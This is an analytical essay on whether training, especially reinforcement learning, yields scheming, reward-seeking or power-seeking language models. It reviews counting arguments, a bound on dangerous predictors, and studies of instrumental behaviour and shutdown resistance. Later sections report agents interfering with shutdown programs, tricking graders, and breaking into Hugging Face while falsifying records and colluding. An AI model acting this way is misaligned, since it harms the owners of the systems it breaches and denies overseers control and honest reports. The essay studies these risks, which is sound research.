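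The dispute then depends on whether schemers are simpler than their rivals. The usual argument for schemers being simpler is that they can have any goal, including a very simple one, while a helpful assistant needs a complicated one. But a plain predictor needs no goal at all. Suppose accurate prediction fixes 10 of the 20 switches, and the reasoning that leads from a goal to predicting well fixes 5 more, with the goal left to chance. Then only 32 of the 1,024 settings that predict accurately produce schemers. These numbers are invented, and the comparison would come out differently if a general reasoner that worked out for itself how to predict took up less space than ordinary predictive machinery. But such a reasoner would have to do a lot of computation at every token.

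Schemers are therefore at a disadvantage, because a transformer has limited computation for each token and any it uses to look for a chance to defect is unavailable for prediction. Carlsmith guesses that this disadvantage substantially outweighs any gain from a simpler goal, partly because honest models and schemers both need to represent concepts such as honesty and human values. Belrose and Pope add that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change a little, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour sharply at a subtle sign that it could succeed.

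They also object to the idea that a network has a separate slot for its goal, which training could fill with one goal as easily as another. Keeping abilities ready for every possible goal is inefficient, and networks usually do better when training shapes the whole system for its task. Carlsmith also thinks real models will probably be messier than this picture suggests.

The forum post *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) compares the dispute to a puzzle about circles. If we draw an equilateral triangle with its corners on a circle, then draw a random line across the circle, the chance that the line is longer than a side of the triangle has no definite value until we specify how to pick the line. The chance is one third if we choose the line's two ends at random on the circle, one half if we choose its midpoint at random along a radius, and one quarter if we choose its midpoint at random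 from the whole disc.

In the comments, the post's author applies this to biology. Of all the genomes that could build an animal as intelligent as a mouse, hardly any would also build legs, yet evolution produces legs fairly easily. The author still gives counting arguments some weight, but less when they are further from how training works. That seems about right, given that in CoinRun, moving the coin in a couple of per cent of the training levels was enough to stop the agent from ignoring it, although countless stranger goals would also have fitted those levels.

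Belrose and Pope put the chance that scheming will emerge spontaneously in future AIs at perhaps 0.1 per cent or less. Carlsmith's figure of 25 per cent is higher partly because it assumes that the AIs have goals and awareness. Refuting an argument for scheming doesn't show that scheming is rare, so Belrose and Pope's low figure has to rest on their claims about what networks learn easily, which they describe only briefly.

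### A bound on dangerous predictors

Bengio and colleagues express rarity as an upper limit on the chance of a bad result from their proposed Predictor and its guardrail, the code that withholds an answer if releasing it would add too much risk of a specified harm. They call a Predictor dangerous if using it with the guardrail would still raise the odds of that harm beyond a chosen threshold, compared with never answering.

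They sort all possible Predictors into bands with similar loss. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band when the weights are random, before training. C_bad is a limit on how many times larger training can make that share within any band. At every point in training,

P(dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

The bound holds because training multiplies the dangerous share in each band by at most C_bad, and that share was at most R_shell before training. After training, it is therefore at most C_bad × R_shell. The overall chance is an average over the bands, so it is also at most C_bad × R_shell.

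Suppose R_shell is one in a billion. If training can make dangerous Predictors at most a thousand times more common within a band, the chance of getting one is at most one in a million. If training can make them up to a hundred million times more common, the limit is one in ten, which offers little reassurance.

Bengio and colleagues argue that R_shell should be tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In their example, the Predictor checks a mental-health chatbot's replies, and severely harming 100 users would require it to miss the danger 100 times per user. If 1 per cent of Predictors made any given error and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000. They present this only as an illustration, and their theorem doesn't assume independence. The errors might not be independent, because a hidden goal could cause all 10,000 of them. If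 one Predictor in a billion had such a goal, R_shell would be at least one in a billion, however many errors the harm required.

The argument depends mostly on the assumption about C_bad. Given a value for C_bad, the theorem is simple algebra, but the algebra doesn't show that the value is small. The reason to expect a small value is that consequence-invariant training never favours a Predictor for its effects on the world, so it could concentrate on dangerous Predictors only by accident. But such accidents do happen, as when students of the owl-loving teacher came to prefer owls. If a dangerous tendency shared weights with accurate prediction in a similar way, C_bad could be large even if training never rewarded harm.

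Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can compute either quantity directly in practice. Finding many dangerous Predictors in one band would disprove a claim that R_shell is small, but failing to find them would not prove it. Bengio and colleagues must also assume that the guardrail would be adequate even with an ideal Predictor, since many answers that each add an acceptable risk could add up to an unacceptable one. The bound also gives no figure for ordinary language models, which learn from raw text and usually work without this guardrail.

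### A test for pretrained models

In the forum post *Testing for consequence-blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS unit test*, Krueger suggested testing for such goals by having a pretrained language model play the prisoner's dilemma from the earlier experiments, in which cooperating increases reward only at the next step. A model that cooperated when only the current reward was supposed to matter would not be consequence-blind.

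Krueger and colleagues designed the game to test learning algorithms, which receive their objective as part of the set-up. A finished language model has to get the objective another way. A prompt could explain it, but the result might depend on the wording. Krueger considers it more straightforward to fine-tune the model on the game with reinforcement learning that counts only the current reward. If the model still cooperated, Krueger would treat this as fairly strong evidence that it was malign, and would suggest investigating further before deploying it.

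The fine-tuning method would need checking first, because one form of Q-learning sometimes settled on cooperation in the original experiments without a language model. Imitation is a harder problem, because the web contains many discussions of the prisoner's dilemma, including arguments for cooperating, and a model might cooperate because it is playing a character who thinks ahead. A reader of the post considered this a central obstacle and suggested looking for behaviour that persists across a surprisingly wide range of prompts. Another comment proposed running the test far from the training data, perhaps in an invented language, where simple imitation should help less.

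Defection would also be hard to interpret. The paper that introduced the game is probably in the training data, and a capable schemer might recognise the test and defect to avoid suspicion. Krueger therefore hopes to catch a model that turns malign during pretraining before it can realise it is being tested, possibly by using more elaborate games that are harder to recognise. The post reports no trial of the method. porby, who has looked for models that should be goal agnostic but aren't, thinks that small experiments can't prove anything about future systems, but that a counterexample would be "a huge update".

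## What does reinforcement learning change?

Krueger proposes a fine-tuning test that would count only the reward for the current move. In contrast, developers who train agents with reinforcement learning usually let the model work through a whole task, score the result, and use that score to make every step the model took more or less likely.

### Credit for what comes later

*Select and Improve* (2026) sets the two kinds of objective side by side. Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of responses that somebody has supplied, much as pretraining does with web text. Reinforcement learning raises the expected score of responses that the model itself produces. Let π(y) be the probability that the model produces response y, and R(y) the score of that response. The expected score is

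J = Σ π(y) R(y)

The score of a given response doesn't depend on the weights, so changing the weights affects J only by changing which responses the model produces:

∇J = Σ R(y) ∇π(y) = E[R ∇log π]

The policy gradient has the same form as the term that ordinary pretraining leaves out, which would reward a model for changing its own training data. In reinforcement learning, the model produces the data, so that term is the whole gradient.

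A response is a series of actions, such as words or commands, and its log-probability is the sum of theirs. Let a_t be the action at step t, s_t everything the model has received and written by then, and r_t the reward at that step. The gradient becomes

∇J = E[Σ_t (r_t + r_{t+1} + … + r_T) ∇log π(a_t | s_t)]

Each action gets credit for all the reward from that step onwards. Earlier rewards drop out because they scale the terms for all possible actions equally, and those terms cancel because the probabilities always sum to 1. Often the only reward comes at the end. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025), for instance, compares three methods that give one reward to a whole generated sequence, so every token gets the same credit.

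Unlike pretraining, which gives an output no credit for later steps, reinforcement learning can give it credit for every remaining step of the task. A later benefit can therefore outweigh an immediate drawback.

### Three steps and one reward

Suppose an agent has to repair a broken payroll program. It can first obtain a password to the server's logs, or it can start with the files it already has. It then looks for the cause and changes the program. An automatic test awards one point if the payroll is correct. The repair succeeds 60 per cent of the time with the logs and 20 per cent without them.

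At first the agent obtains the password in half its attempts, so its average score is 0.4. Training programs commonly subtract this average from the reward, which reduces noise without changing the expected gradient. After one successful attempt with the password, the update looks like this:

| Step | Action | Reward at this step | Weight in the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Obtains the password | 0 | 0.6 |
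| 2 | Finds the cause in the logs | 0 | 0.6 |
| 3 | Repairs the program | 1 | 0.6 |

The first action earned nothing, but the update strengthens it as much as the repair. Failed attempts with the password weaken it, though they are less common than successes. If p is the probability of obtaining the password, the average slope on the score behind that choice is

p(1 − p) × (0.6 − 0.2)

which is 0.1 when p is one half. With a learning rate of 0.2, the agent will obtain the password 90 per cent of the time after about 165 average updates. A model trained to predict the records of human engineers, 30 per cent of whom obtained the password, would settle at 30 per cent however much the logs helped.

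The calculation also leaves out whether the agent had permission. If the developer deducts half a point for each unauthorised password, the average score with the password falls to 0.1, below the 0.2 average without it, and training discourages the habit. But if the checks catch only half the cases, the average with the password is 0.35, and training strengthens the habit.

### When the reward is still accurate prediction

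Developers can also use reinforcement learning on ordinary text. In *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025), the model reasons in writing before each prediction and receives a reward only if its prediction matches the real next token. Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, reward a written thought, c, by how much it improves the prediction:

r(c) = log p(x_t | x_1 … x_{t−1}, c) − log p̄(x_t | x_1 … x_{t−1})

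Here p̄ comes from a slowly updated copy of the model that predicts without writing a thought first. Suppose a text says that 17 times 23 is 391. If the model gives "391" a probability of 0.2 without a thought and 0.9 after writing out the multiplication, the reward is log 4.5, or about 1.5 nats. Averaged over the text, the reward equals the reduction in prediction loss.

The tokens of the thought get credit for what follows them, so they are a means to an end. But the credit stops at the next real token, because the text is fixed. The closest thing to a resource the model can gain is a longer thought, and developers limit its length. Li and colleagues, who train models to predict whole sentences, cap each response at 8,192 tokens.

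This version is slightly further from plain prediction because a second model judges whether the sentence matches the real one. The judge accepts any output that matches the beginning of the real continuation, because the models often wrote several sentences and requiring a match with exactly one proved too strict. A judge can make mistakes, and training will reward outputs that exploit them, which can't happen when the reward is the probability of the real token.

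Hatamizadeh and colleagues raised a small model's average on maths and science tests from 30.3 to 36.0, while further ordinary pretraining on the same text raised it only to 30.9. Their method can therefore make a predictor more capable without rewarding it for any effect on the world. Whether reinforcement learning favours seeking access or resources depends on what raises the score.

### Longer and more varied tasks

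The password in the payroll example took no time to obtain. If obtaining it took ten minutes and saved one minute at each later step, it would save time overall only in tasks with more than ten later steps. Long tasks also contain more obstacles that extra access could remove. But they make it harder to credit the right actions. After a successful attempt with a thousand actions, the update strengthens all of them, including hundreds that made no difference, and it can take very many attempts to separate the useful ones from the rest.

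The variety of training tasks affects what an agent learns from its successes. An agent that only repairs payroll programs can learn to look for the payroll password. If there are a hundred kinds of task, each needing a different kind of access, training reinforces a habit specific to one kind in only about 1 per cent of attempts, but it can reinforce a general tendency to look for access in all of them. Training models on flawed code favoured the broad lesson for the same reason.

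Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2024), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, expected this sort of training to produce planning towards goals. They say a model plans in this way when it represents outcomes it could influence, predicts which plans lead to which outcomes, and consistently picks plans that lead to the outcomes it favours. They argue that planning uses limited data efficiently, especially on long tasks. They leave open whether imitation alone could produce it.

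A stronger forecast is that developers will probably build AIs that seek power much more than present ones do. On this view, today's models still behave largely as simulators of text. As developers spend a larger share of their computing on reinforcement learning, using longer tasks that require more general problem-solving, models will increasingly choose actions for their consequences, and power helps with most goals. Early signs could look ordinary, such as refusing to be distracted or logging in to a server before starting work. Companies would also have an economic reason to build such agents, which are useful, particularly for AI research. A company that declines to build them may lose its lead to one that does.

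The economic part of the argument is plausible, as is the claim that such training strengthens a model's tendency to use methods that help with its tasks. The argument is weaker when it infers that a model wants power because access helped in many training tasks. An agent might learn to collect passwords whenever it repairs software, yet have no tendency to resist being switched off between tasks, when its actions don't affect its score.

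### Which motives can survive selection?

The behavioural selection model, a way of reasoning about that step, treats a trained model as a collection of patterns of computation, each of which influences behaviour in some contexts. A pattern gains influence to the extent that the behaviour it causes leads training to select it.

Suppose a coding agent earns points for passing tests and for getting good reviews from a second model. It can score well by reward-seeking, which means choosing whatever it believes will score highest. Scheming can score just as well during training, and so can a mixture of narrow drives, such as a drive to pass tests in one context and a drive to write tidy explanations in another. If all of these lead to the same actions in training, they earn the same reward, and the updates don't favour one over another.

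The motive the developer intended may earn less reward than any of the other motives. When a test contains an error, an agent that does what the user asked fails it and loses points that a reward-seeker would get. Ngo and colleagues describe a simulated claw that people trained to grab a ball by rating its attempts. It learned to place itself between the ball and the camera, which made it look as if it was grabbing the ball.

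Developers select further among models by inspecting them before release. For example, they might offer a model a high score for doing something harmful. A reward-seeker accepts and is detected, while a capable schemer declines in order to be released. The inspection therefore removes reward-seekers but may leave schemers along with models that have good motives.

Where the reward doesn't determine which motives a model learns, simplicity, speed and the tendencies left by pretraining do. Suppose that narrow habits begin with a thousand times as much influence as reward-seeking, and that each round of training multiplies the odds in favour of reward-seeking by 1.05. The two have equal influence after about 142 rounds. If each round multiplies the odds by only 1.001, this takes about 6,900 rounds. These numbers are invented, and patterns in a network share weights, so they don't compete as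 separate units. But the example shows why the motive that earns the most reward may not become dominant in a training run of limited length.

Pretraining also affects what reinforcement learning can teach, because reinforcement learning can directly strengthen only behaviour that the model tries. If the model would attempt some drastic strategy once in a billion times and training consists of a million attempts, there is only about a 0.1 per cent chance that the strategy ever occurs. If it never occurs, its reward has no effect, however large. What a model tries at first depends mostly on the people and machines it learned to imitate. Decent behaviour also seldom lowers a model's score in mathematics, so a lot of training may do nothing to discourage it. Pretraining gives less protection against a drastic strategy if the model tries milder versions that earn reward. A model rewarded for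 asking for passwords may go on to try passwords it happens to find.

### The same model before and after

The effects of reinforcement learning are easier to isolate by comparing copies of one model from different points in its training than by comparing finished models from different companies, which differ in size, data and much else. Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, gave the same 76 prompts to 16 published copies of OLMo-3-7B-Think, saved at different points in its post-training. The model's reinforcement learning rewarded results that a program can check, such as correct answers in mathematics. The prompts invite conduct like evading shutdown, hiding unwanted behaviour or deceiving people. In one, an AI organising a climate conference learns that sceptics plan to attend. GPT-4o judged the answers.

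| Stage of training | Answers judged instrumental | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 25.0% | 16–36% |
| Direct preference optimisation | 38.2% | 28–49% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1% | 34–58% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 22.4% | 13–32% |
| Final model | 11.8% | 5–20% |

The largest increase between stages came from direct preference optimisation, before reinforcement learning began. That method compares whole answers, so it can strengthen an early part of an answer because of what comes later. But it learns from a fixed set of answers and doesn't score the model's own attempts at a task, so trial and error can't explain that part of the rise. By the end of reinforcement learning, the rate had fallen well below its starting point. In a 32-billion-parameter version, it also fell, from 35.5 per cent after supervised fine-tuning to 22.4 per cent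 at the end.

This counts against the idea that any reinforcement learning makes a model more power-seeking. It is weaker evidence about agents, since solving a maths problem seldom requires access to anything. Each stage also used different data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method, and it didn't include a base model. A second judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, agreed with GPT-4o on only 69 per cent of answers on average, and on 55 per cent at the peak. Alparslan and colleagues also cut answers off at 1,024 tokens. If the later copies reasoned for longer, this limit would have hidden more of their plans from the judges.

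Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found that reward-seeking did grow during reinforcement learning. They used copies of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They trained each copy further on invented documents about the grader, the automatic process that scores a model's work. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs and company leaders who prefer honesty. The other set described a grader that rewards honesty and leaders who prefer finishing the task at all costs. They then gave each model a programming task that it could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

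A late copy broke the promise 87 per cent of the time when the documents said the grader rewards finishing, and 9 per cent when they said it rewards honesty. For an early copy, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent. A further experiment makes it less likely that the late copy was simply better at absorbing documents. On 14 programming tests, the models increasingly followed the grader's supposed preferences over those of users or developers as training went on. When the documents described a conflict between two authorities, neither of them a grader, the effect changed comparatively little.

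Here the base model, prompts and type of document stayed the same, so the amount of reinforcement learning is the likely cause. This doesn't show that the model had power as a goal. Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking to include pursuing a high score either for its own sake or as a means to something else, and their method can't distinguish the two.

### Avoiding shutdown to finish a task

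In early trials of Schlatter and colleagues' shutdown experiment, o3 interfered with the shutdown program in 79 of 100 runs without an instruction to allow shutdown, and in 7 of 100 with one. Palisade Research, the group behind the experiment, suggests that reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming may be partly responsible, because rewarding correct answers may also reward getting round obstacles (reported in Chin, 2026, *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*). This explanation fits the payroll example.

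The experiment can't test that explanation, because nobody compared versions of one model with and without reinforcement learning. Claude and Gemini models had also been trained with it, yet they almost always complied in the same early trials. The companies' models also differ in scale, data and safety training.

Whether a model resists shutdown can also depend on how the prompt is worded. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* concluded from Gemini 2.5 Pro's written reasoning that the model was making a misguided attempt to finish what it took to be its main task. Clearer instructions ended the resistance in Google DeepMind's tests, but worked less well on Grok 4. According to Thorstad, Grok 4 still resisted 67 per cent of the time when told to allow shutdown even if this interrupted its work, but 2 per cent of the time when told that shutdown took priority over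 every other instruction.

If a model resists interruption so that it can finish an assigned task, its resistance is instrumental to that task. A general wish to survive should appear even without an assigned task, and should be harder to remove by changing a sentence in the prompt. The evidence is mixed. Chin reports that Palisade found more resistance when models learned that they would never run again. But Thorstad notes that in the DeepMind team's version, three models stopped resisting when told that developers would wipe them and replace them with something more capable.

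### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, some agents that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym, a set of computer-security tasks, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, were exchanging messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their task.

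The agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it into passing them. They cared less about finding the answers, because many had already concluded that their tasks were impossible. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, lists other reasons that agents gave for joining, including obtaining credentials and shared infrastructure. Much as in the payroll example, but on a large scale, access was valuable for the score it might lead to.

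Agents volunteered for experiments that could ruin their own attempt but give the others information, which would be odd if they cared only about their own score. This may be partly because recruiters approached agents that were nearly out of budget, or told them that they had no score left to lose. METR also describes a general inclination to help peers, which the agents could have learned from text about people.

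The agents tried to falsify the record of their actions but showed little interest in disguising their written reasoning. METR isn't sure why, but suggests that reinforcement learning may have taught them not to worry about a scorer reading their reasoning, since OpenAI tries to avoid training on it. In that case, the difference would result directly from what the reward did and did not depend on, but the agents could also have got that idea from the published description of ExploitGym.

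METR could not determine what caused the behaviour, because how it arose in training was out of scope and the investigators could not run the main model involved. OpenAI says agents had been using unsanctioned message boards during training since May. If this raised their scores, training could have strengthened it, but the inquiry did not cover those months. The test itself is another possible cause. A reader of the forum version, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, pointed out that ExploitGym instructs agents to hack and that roughly 30 to 40 per cent of its target programs can't be broken into in the intended way, so an agent given one of those targets can pass only by cheating.

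Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) come closer to a causal test in *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker*. They gave an Anthropic model large-scale reinforcement learning in 80 environments that they knew a model could cheat, then put it through simulations of recent incidents, including the one at Hugging Face. Before this training, the model never carried out an unauthorised attack. Afterwards, it attacked outside systems to obtain an answer key, even after describing them as real, and tried to get round safety monitoring.

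Since the simulations were the same before and after, the prompts can't explain the change. But the study compared the trained model with the starting model, not with one trained for equally long in environments where cheating was impossible. So it shows what rewarding cheating can do, but not how much of the effect reinforcement learning with sound tests would produce. The trained model seemed well behaved wherever there was no clear grader or no way to gain from misconduct. Qi and colleagues also looked for self-preservation, sabotage of research and attempts to gain reward beyond the current task, and found no evidence of any of these.
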